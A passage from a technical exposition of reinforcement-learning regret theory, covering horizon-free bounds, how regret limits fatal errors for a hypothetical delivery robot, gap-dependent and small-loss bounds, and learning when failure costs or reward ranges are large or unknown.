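Optimism turns the regret into a sum of bonuses. The true optimal value of the starting state is at most V₁, so the regret in an episode is at most V₁ minus the value of the policy that the algorithm actually plays. Apart from chance fluctuations, that difference is the sum of the overestimates along the robot's path, and each overestimate is about as large as the bonus for that step. The main part of the regret is therefore a sum of terms √(Var/n) over all steps of all episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz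 inequality,

sum of √(Var/n) ≤ √(sum of 1/n) × √(sum of Var).

The sum of 1/n is about SA · log(KH), because each state-action pair contributes roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows logarithmically. The sum of the variances is harder to bound. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so if every step reached that limit, the variances would add up to KH/4 over K episodes and the regret bound would scale as √(SAHK). Getting √(SAK) requires showing that the variances in one episode add up to at most a constant, regardless of the number of steps.

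We can expect this because, if we follow a single policy and use that policy's own values, the variances along an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the return (leaving aside randomness in the rewards themselves). A return between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, regardless of the episode's length. Zanette and Brunskill used this type of argument to obtain a bound that depends on the maximum return. In the new proof, however, the values aren't those of the policy the algorithm follows, and the result must hold with high probability as well as on average.

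Zhang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single episode and the true optimal values. Let s_h and a_h be the state and action at step h, and write E_h for the average over possible next states. The variance at step h is

Var_h = E_h[(V*_{h+1})²] − (E_h[V*_{h+1}])².

Now add and subtract the square of the value of the state that the learner actually reaches next, and sum over the episode. The value after the last step is 0, so we can shift the index of one of the sums by a step, which gives

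ΣVar_h = Σ{E_h[(V*_{h+1})²] − V*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})²} + Σ{V*_h(s_h)² − (E_h[V*_{h+1}])²} − V*₁(s₁)².

The final term only makes the total smaller, so we can drop it.

In the sum before it, write x for V*_h(s_h) and y for E_h[V*_{h+1}]. Then x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), which is at most 2(x − y), because neither value exceeds 1 and x is at least y. The difference x − y consists of the reward at step h plus whatever the learner gave up by taking a_h instead of the best action. Call the total given up over the episode L. The rewards add up to at most 1, so

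ΣVar_h ≤ 2 + 2L + Σ{E_h[(V*_{h+1})²] − V*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})²}.

The cap limits both the values, which gives the factor of 2, and the total reward, which gives the constant 2. If we knew only that each reward was at most 1, that constant would become 2H, and we would also have to allow for larger values. We also need the rewards to be non-negative, because a negative reward could make x smaller than y, and the inequality would then fail.

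The remaining sum compares the average squared value of the next state with the squared value of the state that actually came up. Each term is zero on average, but the terms can add up by chance. A standard inequality for such sums, due to Freedman, shows that with high probability the total is at most about the square root of the summed variances of the *squared* values. We don't know those variances either, but we can treat them in the same way, which brings in fourth powers, then eighth powers, and so on. Let T₁ be the sum of the variances of the values in the episode, T₂ the same for their squares and T₄ for their fourth powers. Leaving out small terms, and writing C for a logarithmic factor, we get

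T₁ ≤ 2(1 + L) + C√T₂,

T₂ ≤ 4(1 + L) + C√T₄,

T₄ ≤ 8(1 + L) + C√T₈.

This step also needs the cap, because values between 0 and 1 stay in that range when we raise them to a power, while larger values would grow rapidly.

We can stop after about log₂H rounds. The last T is at most H, and each inequality takes a square root as we work back to the first, so a million becomes 1,000, then 32, 5.6, 2.4 and 1.5. The multipliers 2, 4 and 8 shrink in the same way. Over all K episodes, the variances therefore add up to about 2K plus smaller terms, compared with the crude estimate of KH/4. After we combine the bounds, the amount given up through poor actions still appears on the right-hand side, but inside a square root, so we can solve the inequality for the regret. The solution is of order √(SAK) + S²A, times logarithms.

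This argument still has a gap. The bonus uses the count from the last update, so in a very long episode the robot could try an action a million times while its bonus still reflected a single try. The sum of 1/n would then be far larger than a logarithm. To fill the gap, we stop adding up bonuses as soon as a count reaches a power of two, and record a loss of 1 for the rest of that episode. This happens in at most 1,250 episodes, so it adds at most 1,250 to the robot's regret bound. A loss of 1 is always enough because of the cap, even if the rest of the episode is a complete failure.

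### Removing the last logarithm

Logarithms of H enter this proof in several ways, including through the number of rounds in the recursion and the sum of 1/n. The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues avoided the recursion by bounding the variance of a product of two random quantities. To handle the sum of 1/n, its learner collects enough data on each action at the start. If the learner begins with N₀ tries of an action and ends with N, the sum is about log(N/N₀) instead of log N. Very long episodes increase both N₀ and N, so with enough initial data their ratio doesn't depend on H.

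Zhou and colleagues identified a further obstacle. The estimated probabilities for an action must give accurate averages for all H value functions, V*₁ to V*_H, at once. The more functions there are, the more likely it is that at least one average is inaccurate by chance, and allowing for this across H functions adds a factor of log H to the bound. Checking the probability of each next state separately would cover all possible value functions, but would add a factor of S instead.

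Their solution starts from the fact that optimal values never rise as time runs out. With one more step available, the learner can do what it would have done with fewer steps and then take any action. Since no reward is negative, the extra step can't lower its total reward. The value of the robot's mail room is 1 with seven or more steps left, 0.9 with three to six, and 0 with two or fewer. Working this out for all ten states gives just nine different value functions, and there would still be nine if the episode lasted 20 million steps.

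Other environments have value functions that keep changing. If the robot has to get through a door that opens on one attempt in a hundred, its chance of success with t attempts left is 1 − 0.99^t, which is different for every t. We therefore round every value down to a multiple of some small number ε. The rounded value of a state can only fall as time runs out, and since it starts at 1 or less, it can fall at most 1/ε times. Across S states there are at most S/ε falls, so there are at most 1 + S/ε different rounded value functions, whatever the horizon. This count depends on the cap as well as on non-negative rewards, because a higher maximum value would allow more falls.

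Simple rounding can create variance that wasn't there. If half of the next states have values just above 0.01 and half just below, the variance is almost zero, but rounding down to multiples of 0.01 turns the values into 0.01 and 0. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values that are more than about 2ε from the average. For the rest, they check each next state separately, which adds a factor of S. The variance of this remaining part adds up to at most 10εS per episode on average. With their choice of ε = 1/S², that bound is 10/S, which cancels the extra factor of S.

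The limit of 10εS comes from a new bound on how much the optimal value varies during an episode. The variation at each step is the distance between the optimal value of the state the learner reaches and the average over the states it might have reached. These distances add up to at most 2S per episode on average, for any policy and any horizon. The proof again uses the cap and the fact that values fall as fewer steps remain.

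The learner also has to gather its initial data without devoting too many episodes to exploration alone. The 2026 algorithm assigns an estimate of exactly 1, the cap, to any action the learner hasn't explored enough. The learner follows its optimistic policy until it reaches such an action, then explores from there for the rest of the episode. To leave enough time for this, it plans only for the first part of the episode and reserves a short stretch at the end. If it hasn't reached an underexplored action by then, it acts at random for the remaining steps.

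Stopping early loses only a little reward. If we divide the episode into m equal blocks, dropping the last one reduces the best possible return by a fraction of at most about S/(m − S). Because the return is capped, the absolute loss is at most 2S/m per episode, and with a large enough m the total loss over K episodes is at most about √(SAK).

The formal theorem requires at least 200 states, at least eight actions and a very long horizon, conditions that the headline bound leaves out. With 200 states, an episode must have at least about 8 trillion steps, or about 2,500 years for a controller issuing a hundred commands a second. The horizon condition is less restrictive than it seems, because for shorter horizons log H is no larger than the other logarithms in the bound, and the 2021 result is already good enough.

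Zhou and colleagues ask whether the S⁸A³ burn-in term can be reduced or eliminated, and the question is still open. Without that term, finite environments with long episodes would be no harder to learn than contextual bandits, apart from logarithmic factors. A proof that every algorithm needs a burn-in term that grows faster than SA would instead show that the two problems differ in difficulty when K is small.

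### Without the cap, or with negative rewards

The cap doesn't have to be 1, because a different maximum return only rescales the bound. But the proof needs some finite cap. Without one, no finite initial estimate is guaranteed to be optimistic, and there is no finite bound on the loss in an episode where a count reaches a power of two.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Horizon-free Learning for Markov Decision Processes and Games*, also loosened the cap by limiting only the expected total reward, so a lucky or noisy episode can exceed the cap. Their learner needs about S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε episodes, again with no dependence on H.

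Negative rewards cause a different problem, even when every return stays within narrow limits. Suppose a machine goes round a loop of states, earning ½ on one move, losing ½ on the next and getting nothing on the others. Its total is always −½, 0 or ½, but the value of each state rises and falls as time runs out, in a cycle as long as the loop. If loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states are placed side by side, the combined pattern repeats only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030 steps, so these 41 states have 30,030 different value functions. With non-negative rewards and a total of at most 1, rounding to multiples of ½ would leave at most 83. The counting argument therefore no longer works with negative rewards, although the example doesn't prove that horizon-free learning is impossible with them.

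Taking random actions at the end of an episode also relies on rewards being non-negative, because then nothing the robot does, even driving down the stairs, can reduce what it has already earned. With a penalty of −10 for a fall, a robot still moving after its delivery could lose far more in the final stretch than it had earned earlier in the episode.

Rewriting the penalty as a missed reward doesn't make the 2026 theorem apply. An exact rewrite needs a step counter, which makes the number of states at least as large as the horizon. The theorem requires a horizon thousands of times larger than the cube of the number of states, so no episode length can satisfy both conditions. The 2021 bound still applies, but the counter increases the robot's states from ten to 200, which raises the burn-in term from 500 to 200,000, before constants and logarithms.

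## How many fatal errors a regret bound allows

A regret bound limits the total reward a learner loses, so it also limits how many fatal errors the learner can make, even if they cause all of the loss. For the delivery robot, this limit is thousands of falls, far more than the robot needs to learn that the stairs are dangerous.

### From regret to failures

Call an episode fatal if it contains a fatal error, and let p_k be the chance of this under the policy that the learner plays in episode k. Suppose that fatal episodes earn at most V* − D on average, and that all other episodes earn at most V* on average. Then

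V_k ≤ p_k(V* − D) + (1 − p_k)V* = V* − D·p_k,

so episode k adds at least D·p_k to the regret. Summing over all K episodes and dividing by D gives

expected number of fatal episodes ≤ expected regret ÷ D.

With the back corridor, V* is 1, and a robot that falls before delivering gets no reward, so D = 1. For ten states, five actions and a million episodes, √(SAK) is about 7,071. Without its constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 7,071 falls, or seven a day for almost three years. When the fall probabilities p_k sum to 7,071, the typical difference between that sum and the actual number of falls is at most about 84.

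A robot could use up this allowance by driving straight down the stairs in 7,071 episodes, by crossing the landing in about 70,700 episodes and falling in a tenth of them, or by bumping into the mail-room wall in 7,071 episodes and never falling. The regret is the same in each case. The allowance grows with the number of episodes, to about 70,700 falls after a hundred million.

The inequality requires that episodes without a fatal error earn at most V* on average. This is always true if V* is 1, but it can fail if the best policy is risky. Suppose the managers lock the back corridor, which leaves five states. The best policy is now to cross the landing, and V* is 0.9. Successful episodes earn 1, which is more than V*, so the condition fails. A robot that crosses in every episode has no regret, yet it falls about 100,000 times in a million episodes.

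If fatal episodes earn nothing and no episode can earn more than 1, a different version always holds:

expected number of fatal episodes ≤ K(1 − V*) + expected regret.

Here K(1 − V*) is the number of failures under the best policy, which is 100,000 in the building with the locked corridor. The regret term covers the learner's additional failures. With five states and five actions, √(SAK) is 5,000, so the total is 105,000.

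### Late fatal errors

The quantity D is the reward that a fatal episode misses, so it depends on when the fall happens. Suppose a delivery earns 0.95 and the robot earns the other 0.05 by bringing a signed receipt back to the mail room. A robot that falls on the way back has already collected 95% of the reward. D is then 0.05, and the limit rises to 7,071 ÷ 0.05, or about 141,000 falls, which is one episode in seven. (The robot would also need extra states to record whether it has the receipt, and these would raise the limit further.)

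However violent the fall, a fatal error in this model loses only the reward left in the episode. The regret is the same whether the robot breaks in a fall down the stairs or just loses the receipt. The bound allows a fatal error in every episode if less than 0.7% of the return remains when it happens.

The 2026 algorithm of Zhou and colleagues acts at random at the end of each episode, relying on how little the end matters. In the smallest environment that the formal theorem covers, this random stretch lasts roughly 470,000 of about 8 trillion steps if the learner has a million episodes. Giving up the reward from these stretches adds at most about 24 to the regret over all million episodes, even if every stretch ends in a fatal error.

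### Burn-in and constants

The figure of 7,071 includes only the leading term. The burn-in term in the 2021 bound of Zhang and colleagues allows the robot another 500 falls, and the leading term overtakes it after S³A = 5,000 episodes, or five days at a thousand episodes a day. In the 2026 bound the burn-in term is 12.5 billion, so all of the robot's million episodes could be fatal without violating that bound. At the same rate, the bound would rule out a fatal error in every episode only after about 34,000 years.

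The algorithm may do well during the burn-in, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Sometimes the burn-in is a result of how the proof was done. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the burn-in term for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, using a modified version of Monotonic Value Propagation. Earlier analyses of such algorithms needed far more than S² samples, because a table of transition probabilities has on the order of S² entries for each action. The new analysis avoids this requirement.

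If an episode earns at most 1, their bound is the smaller of √(SAHK) and K. It still guarantees nothing during the robot's first SAH = 1,000 episodes, because √(SAHK) exceeds K until then. A lower bound of the same form shows that no learner can do better in the worst environment, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

Some early loss is also unavoidable for a learner that never gets a reset. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that for every algorithm, even one with prior knowledge, there is an environment in which it loses at least a quarter of a unit of reward per step, on average, for the first DSA/32 steps. D is the environment's diameter, the longest average time the fastest route takes from one state to another. Every state in these environments stays reachable, so the loss comes from exploring and not from fatal errors.

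Constants and logarithms can matter as much as burn-in. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lists the logarithms that earlier papers leave out, for the case where transition probabilities can change from step to step. For Monotonic Value Propagation, the extra factor is log K, which is 13.8 for a million episodes. This would raise the robot's limit from 7,071 falls to about 98,000, almost as many as if it always took the short way. For Zanette and Brunskill's 2019 algorithm, the factor is log³K, or about 2,600, which would raise the limit above the number of episodes.

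These logarithms come from exploration bonuses large enough to keep every estimate optimistic with high probability. Zamir and colleagues let the logarithm in the bonus shrink as data accumulate, accepting that some estimates will be too low. This gave the first bound on expected regret that matches the lower bound without extra logarithms, provided K is large enough.

A million episodes is far too few for the robot to learn from its falls. The algorithm's bonus includes the term 4,096·H²·S·L/n, where n is the number of tries and L is a logarithm of about 67. This term alone stays above 20, the largest total reward the setting allows in a 20-step episode, until the robot has tried an action about 55 million times at the same step. Until then, every action has the highest possible estimate, so the robot's choices don't depend on anything it has experienced. Zamir and colleagues did not try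 to optimize the constants and expect much smaller ones to work.

### Allowed and unavoidable failures

A good learner may fall fewer times than the upper limit of thousands. The √(SAK) lower bound relies on nearly equally good actions, which take tens of thousands of tries to tell apart in a problem of the robot's size. An action that is always fatal is usually much easier to recognize.

Suppose a learner has to pass through ten rooms in a row. Each room has five doors. One leads to the next room and the other four are fatal, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It tries the doors one at a time, never repeats a fatal one, and after each reset goes back through the doors it already knows to be safe. In each room it makes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 fatal choices before finding the right door, all equally likely, for an average of 2. Over the ten rooms it dies 20 times on average and at most 40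 times, and after that it never dies again, however many episodes it plays. No strategy can have a lower average if the safe door is equally likely to be any of the five.

The same method works if the bad doors kill only sometimes. If a door is fatal one time in ten, the learner may go through it safely for a while, but it dies there at most once if it avoids the door after that death, so the limit of 40 deaths still holds. In the robot's building, only two actions can cause a fall: driving east or south from the landing. A robot that never repeated an action that had sent it down the stairs would fall at most twice in a million episodes.

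This rule does badly when no perfectly safe policy exists. In the building with the locked corridor, the robot would stop crossing the landing after its first fall there and never deliver another parcel. It would lose 0.9 per episode, or close to 900,000 over a million episodes. An algorithm with a guarantee for all environments has to do well in both buildings without knowing which one it is in, so after a fall it has to consider that the landing may still be the best route.

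The rule also works only if the harm immediately follows the mistake. If a wrong turn drained the battery and the robot stopped ten moves later, it couldn't identify which move to avoid.

General algorithms often repeat a fatal action many more times than they need to in the robot's building. With the constants in its proof, Monotonic Value Propagation keeps the estimate for any action at 1 for the first 512 tries. The safe corridor's estimate is also 1, its true value, so if the algorithm breaks ties the wrong way, the robot could drive south from the landing and down the stairs 512 times. Smaller constants would reduce this number in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

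### Bounds for clear-cut dangers

*Gap-dependent bounds* give better guarantees when the wrong actions are clearly worse than the right ones. The gap of an action is

Δ_h(s,a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a),

the reward that the learner gives up by taking action a in state s at step h and acting perfectly afterwards. Early in an episode, driving south from the landing has a gap of 1 and driving east has a gap of 0.1. A fatal error late in the episode has a small gap for the same reason that it has a small D.

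If outcomes are random, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² tries to recognize that an action with gap Δ is worse than the best one, and each try loses Δ on average. The total loss is therefore about 1/Δ, times a logarithm of K. The logarithm appears because a good action can look bad after a run of bad luck, so the learner must occasionally retry actions it has rejected. As K grows from a million to a hundred million episodes, log K grows by a third while √K grows tenfold.

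Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved a bound of this kind for Monotonic Value Propagation, again allowing the transition probabilities to change from step to step. Rescaled so that an episode earns at most 1, and without the less important logarithms, it is

(sum of v/Δ over all wrong actions + N·v/Δ_min + SAH³·max(S, H)) × log K.

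Here v measures the randomness of outcomes and is at most about 1. N is the number of optimal actions, counted separately for every state and step, and Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. For the robot, the term SAH³·max(S, H) is 8 million. Because this term is multiplied by log K, the bound becomes informative only after about 150 million episodes, so it gives no useful limit on the robot's fatal errors in its first million.

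The bound also weakens when two harmless choices have nearly equal value. If two harmless routes differ in value by 0.001, the smallest gap, Δ_min, is at most 0.001, and N·v/Δ_min is at least 1,000·N·v. The theorem limits only the total loss, so uncertainty about which harmless route is better increases the number of deaths it allows.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, in some environments, any algorithm must lose about v/Δ times log K for each wrong action. Their example includes a state that the learner rarely reaches. Over enough episodes, such states can add substantially to the regret, though researchers often neglect them in worst-case analysis. The learner has to make about as many mistakes in a rarely visited stairwell as in a busy one before it knows what to do there, but spread over more episodes.

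Some gap-dependent bounds don't grow with K, but they hold only with high probability. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that these bounds are compatible with its proof that expected regret must grow with log K. A bound that holds with 99% probability doesn't limit regret in the remaining 1% of cases. If the learner settled permanently on a fatal action in those cases, the expected number of deaths over a million episodes would be about 10,000, even if there were few deaths in the other 99%.

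### When the best policy rarely fails

*Small-loss bounds*, which use costs instead of rewards, depend on how often the best policy fails. Suppose an episode costs 1 if the robot doesn't deliver its parcel and 0 if it does. The best policy's average cost, written c*, is then 1 − V*.

The corresponding bounds for rewards are of little use here because they scale with √(K·V*), which is no better than √K when V* is 1. In *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain that every policy is optimal if the best possible reward is 0, but there may still be terrible policies if the lowest possible cost is 0, so a small bound is more informative for costs. They proved bounds that scale with √(K·c*) plus a term growing only with log K, for an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of an episode's cost and then acts on its average.

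For finite environments with changing transition probabilities, the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues bounds regret by √(SAHK·c*) + SAH, if we rescale the maximum cost to 1 and ignore constants and logarithms. The table applies this bound to a million episodes of a problem the size of the robot's, with S = 10, A = 5 and H = 20.

| Failure rate of the best policy | Failures under the best policy | Extra failures from √(SAHK·c*) | Extra failures from SAH |
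|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3,162 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The worst-case bound, √(SAHK), would allow about 31,600 extra failures in every row. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the part that grows with √K disappears, leaving 1,000 failures times logarithms. The proof of the paper's main bound includes a factor of 4,000(log₂K)³, which is about 32 million for a million episodes, so the table shows how the bound scales but does not give a guarantee for a real robot.

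A bound that depends on the variance of returns helps to explain why K drops out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, proved one for environments with the same transition probabilities at every step and returns between 0 and 1. Without logarithms, it is

R ≤ C√(Var₁ + Var₂ + … + Var_K) + C²,

where R is the regret, Var_k is the variance of the return under the policy that the learner plays in episode k, and C = S^1.5·A. An episode's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the variance of such a quantity is never larger than its average. The variances therefore add up to at most the total expected cost, which is K·c* + R. If a perfectly safe policy exists, then c* = 0 and

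R ≤ C√R + C².

Solving this for R gives an upper bound of about 2.6C², regardless of the number of episodes. As failures become rarer, returns become more predictable, so the learner can estimate them from fewer episodes and fails even less often. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024) proved in *More Benefits of Being Distributional* that, in general, a variance-based bound implies a small-loss bound.

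For the robot, 2.6C² is about 65,000, which is higher than the √(SAK) limit until about 86 million episodes have passed, so the small-loss bound is better only for longer runs. The small-loss bound depends on the horizon only through logarithms, which is an advantage over the SAH term in the table. With a million steps per episode instead of 20, SAH would be 50 million.

Regret bounds also differ in which variance they use. One version of the bound in Zanette and Brunskill's 2019 paper depends on the most unpredictable action in the environment. In the robot's building, crossing the landing has a variance of 0.09, which keeps the leading term at √(0.09·SAHK), or about 9,500, even long after the robot has switched to the corridor. The 2024 bound uses only the variance of the policies the robot plays, and the corridor has no variance.

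Low failure rates also make the risks of different actions easier to compare. Suppose one action fails 1% of the time and another 2%. The gap is 0.01, so an ordinary gap-dependent bound would include a factor of 1/0.01 = 100. For contextual bandits, Wang, Oertell and colleagues proved a bound in which we can divide the gap by the best action's failure rate. This gives a relative gap of 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the factor of 100 disappears. A difference of 0.01 is easier to detect between these small risks than between risks near 50%, because the outcomes vary less.

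None of these bounds rules out the first failures. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the SAH term is unavoidable in the worst environment, even if a perfectly safe policy exists. Their related lower bound uses a deterministic environment in which a learner must try about half of all combinations of state, action and step to find a near-optimal policy. The ten rooms needed only about 20 deaths because the safe doors never changed. If a different door could be safe at every step, the learner would have to search again at every step, because before its first try there it would have no data to distinguish a safe door from a fatal one.

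## When a failure costs far more than an episode can earn

Suppose that each fall puts somebody in hospital, and that the managers consider one fall as bad as 1,000 deliveries are good. A fall now has a return of −1,000. A delivery still earns 1, an idle run still earns 0, and the reset still takes the robot back to the mail room. The earlier guarantees still hold after rescaling, but they are about a thousand times weaker.

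### The factor of C + 1

Write C for the cost of a failure. Returns now lie between −C and 1, so their range is C + 1. As with the penalty of 10, we can add C to every return and divide by C + 1, which makes a regret bound measured in deliveries C + 1 times as large:

Regret ≤ (C + 1)√(SAK).

This again omits constants, logarithms, the burn-in term and the step counter needed to rewrite the penalty exactly. Over the robot's million episodes, the bound is 1,001 × 7,071, or about 7.1 million. A perfect robot would earn one million in that time, so a robot that never left the mail room would have a regret of one million. The bound is larger than that, so it doesn't guarantee that learning beats doing nothing.

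Accuracy becomes more expensive still, because the number of episodes grows with the square of the rescaling factor. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about

SA(C + 1)²/ε² episodes.

With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 5 × 10¹¹ episodes, or 1.4 million years at a thousand episodes a day. The table's last column gives the number of episodes after which the regret bound falls below an idle robot's regret.

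| Cost of a fall | Regret bound after a million episodes | Episodes for an accuracy of 0.01 | Episodes until the bound beats idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,071 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 78,000 | 60 million | 6,050 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 million | 5 × 10¹¹ | 50 million |
| 100,000 | 707 million | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹¹ |

Raising the penalty for a fall in the model doesn't reduce the number of falls that the bound allows. Each fall now loses 1,001 compared with a delivery, and 7.1 million divided by 1,001 is 7,071, the same as before.

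The burn-in term grows more slowly, in proportion to C + 1 for both regret and accuracy, but it can start very high. In the guarantee of Zhou and colleagues, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy includes the term S⁸A³/ε. After rescaling, this term comes to about 10¹⁵ episodes for the robot, far more than the 5 × 10¹¹ from the leading term.

No algorithm can avoid the factor of C + 1 in the worst case. Changing the rewards in the hardest contextual bandit from 0 and 1 to −C and 1 multiplies the √(SAK) lower bound by C + 1. But even the best policy in that bandit fails about half the time, and nobody would run a robot that injured someone on every second trip. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the small-loss bound from the previous section removes the √K and allows about 1,000 failures times logarithms, however long the robot runs. Each failure still adds 1,001 to the regret.

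A bound can therefore be independent of the horizon and still depend heavily on the range. Lengthening the episodes from 20 steps to 20 million leaves a horizon-free bound unchanged, while raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the regret by ten and the number of episodes needed by a hundred. The range can also grow with the horizon if failures can repeat within an episode. A robot that falls once and lies still can lose at most C per episode, but one that can injure somebody at each of its 20 steps can lose 20C.

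### When nobody knows the range

The rescaling needs a value for C, and the managers may not know how bad a fall could be. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in bandits with a single context, where each episode is one choice among A actions. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, assumed that all rewards lie between m and M, but that the learner knows neither bound.

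They distinguish *worst-case* bounds, which cover every problem with the same range, from *fixed-problem* bounds, whose constants can depend on the problem, as in the gap-dependent bounds of the previous section. If the learner knows the range, one algorithm can achieve regret of order √K in the worst case and log K on each fixed problem.

Without that knowledge, the worst-case rate survives. Hadiji and Stoltz give an algorithm with a regret of at most

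7(M − m)√(AK ln A) + 10(M − m)A ln A.

The learner tries each action once, measures later rewards relative to the average of those first rewards, and uses the data to adjust how strongly it reacts to differences. It also picks a random action now and then. It doesn't need to know the range M − m, but the bound still depends on it. With five actions, a million episodes and a range of 1,001, the bound is about 20 million.

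The logarithmic rate for fixed problems is no longer achievable. Some algorithms come arbitrarily close to it, but only by giving up useful guarantees for finite K. Worst-case and fixed-problem bounds also trade off against each other. If the worst-case regret on problems of range 1 is at most Φ, then the regret on a fixed problem must grow at least as fast as K/Φ. An algorithm with Φ = √K therefore has regret of order √K even on easy problems. An algorithm with Φ = K^0.75 can reduce the fixed-problem rate to K^0.25. For a million episodes, these last two rates are about 31,600 and 32, ignoring constants.

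The proof compares two versions of a problem, one of which contains a rare jackpot. In the first version, an action is worse than the best one by 0.1 on average. In the second, the same action also gives an extra reward of 2,000 once in 10,000 tries, which raises its average by 0.2 and makes it the best action by 0.1. A learner that has tried the action 100 times has had only a 1% chance of seeing the jackpot, so its data usually look the same in both versions. If the learner knew that no reward could exceed 1, it could rule out the jackpot. Raising an action's average from 0.5 to 0.6 would then require replacing at least a fifth of its ordinary rewards with rewards of 1, and the learner would soon notice.

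The trade-off comes from the size of the jackpot. Let Δ be the gap between the action and the best one, and let the jackpot's probability be 8Φ/K. To make the action best by Δ, the jackpot must raise the action's average reward by 2Δ, so its size must be about 2Δ ÷ (8Φ/K) = ΔK/(4Φ). This is also roughly the range of the new problem, so the worst-case guarantee there is that range times Φ, or ΔK/4. A learner that never chose the action would lose ΔK, so to keep its guarantee it must choose the action at least three-quarters of the time. That requires finding the jackpot, which takes on the order of K/(8Φ) tries. The original problem has no jackpot, but the learner must make a similar number of tries to rule one out, losing Δ on each.

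The exact theorem gives a lower bound of K/(16Φ) tries of each wrong action as K becomes large. With Φ = √K, the bound is only about 62 tries in a million episodes, fewer than the roughly 1,400 a learner needs to detect a gap of 0.1 even when it is given the range. In a trillion episodes, the bound is 62,500 tries, while detecting the gap takes about 2,800.

In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 rounds, Hadiji and Stoltz also compared their algorithm with UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm whose bonus depends on an assumed scale for the rewards. When the assumed scale was much too large, UCB chose almost at random. When it was a hundred times too small, UCB often settled on a wrong action, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Their algorithm performed equally well at every scale, and better than UCB did with the correct scale.

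### Losses with no lower limit

The jackpot argument applies as long as the upper end of the range is unknown, even if the lower end is known. The robot's managers, by contrast, know that a run can't return more than 1, but they don't know how large a loss an accident can cause.

Learning is much easier when only the lower end of the reward range is unknown than when only the upper end is. The learner doesn't have to keep trying actions that look bad in case they yield a very large reward. The action that looks best could still lead to a very large loss, but the learner chooses that action most of the time, so it will find out without extra exploration. Hadiji and Stoltz show that a learner who knows only the upper end can achieve a worst-case regret of 4(M − m)√(AK) + 2(M − m). Logarithmic regret is also possible on fixed problems. They conjecture that one algorithm can achieve both, but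 do not prove it.

The logarithmic result holds even if losses have no lower limit. *Finite-time Regret Bound of a Bandit Algorithm for the Semi-bounded Support Model* (Honda and Takemura, 2012) studies rewards that are at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. For each action, its algorithm computes D, the smallest information-theoretic distance between the action's results and any distribution of rewards whose average is above the best average seen so far. D measures how surprising the results would be if the action's true average were that high. The algorithm stops trying an action once the number of tries multiplied by D exceeds about log K, so it tries a bad action about (log K)/D times, plus a constant.

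D measures how easily a good action could be mistaken for a bad one. It doesn't depend on whether the learner knows a lower limit, because allowing the good action to have extra disasters would only lower its average. Honda and Takemura do require the probability of very large losses to shrink at least exponentially with their size. Hadiji and Stoltz cite a 2015 result by Honda and Takemura that requires only a finite average.

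We can apply this to the robot by treating each route as a single action. Suppose the back corridor now has an average return of 0.95 because a locked door sometimes stops the robot. The robot still falls down the stairs one time in ten when it takes the landing. (If the corridor always earned the maximum of 1, a single fall on the landing would show that the corridor was at least as good.) The table gives the leading term for a million episodes.

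| Cost of a fall | Gap between routes | Tries of the landing | Expected falls | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 669 | 67 | 33 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 63 | 6 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21 | 2 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 million |

As the penalty C for a fall grows, the robot needs fewer tries, because a single fall is strong evidence against the landing. But the number of tries shrinks only slowly, while the loss per try grows in proportion to C. When C is a million, the robot falls about once, and that fall cancels the reward from a million deliveries.

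Regret can be logarithmic even when losses have no limit, because regret is the number of bad tries multiplied by the gap, and the theorem limits the number of tries for each fixed problem but not the gap. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) point out that any strategy that tries every action at least once has a regret of at least the sum of the gaps.

No worst-case regret bound can exist without a limit on the gap between the actions' returns. Suppose one action returns 1 and the other returns −C. Before the first episode, the learner has no data to tell them apart, and it must choose one of them with probability at least one half. If that is the bad one, the expected regret after one episode is at least (C + 1)/2. Since C can be arbitrarily large, any proposed bound fails for some problem.

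### Heavy-tailed losses

A limit on the gap doesn't require a limit on individual losses. Suppose the loss from an accident exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, for any x above 1. Then one accident in a thousand causes a loss above 100, and one in a million causes a loss above 10,000. The losses have no maximum and their variance is infinite, but their average is only 3.

Distributions like this are *heavy-tailed*. Researchers usually describe them by their moments. The *moment* of order α is the average of |X|^α, where X is the reward or loss. A finite moment of order 2 guarantees a finite variance, while a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2 guarantees only a finite average. In the accident example, every moment of order below 1.5 is finite.

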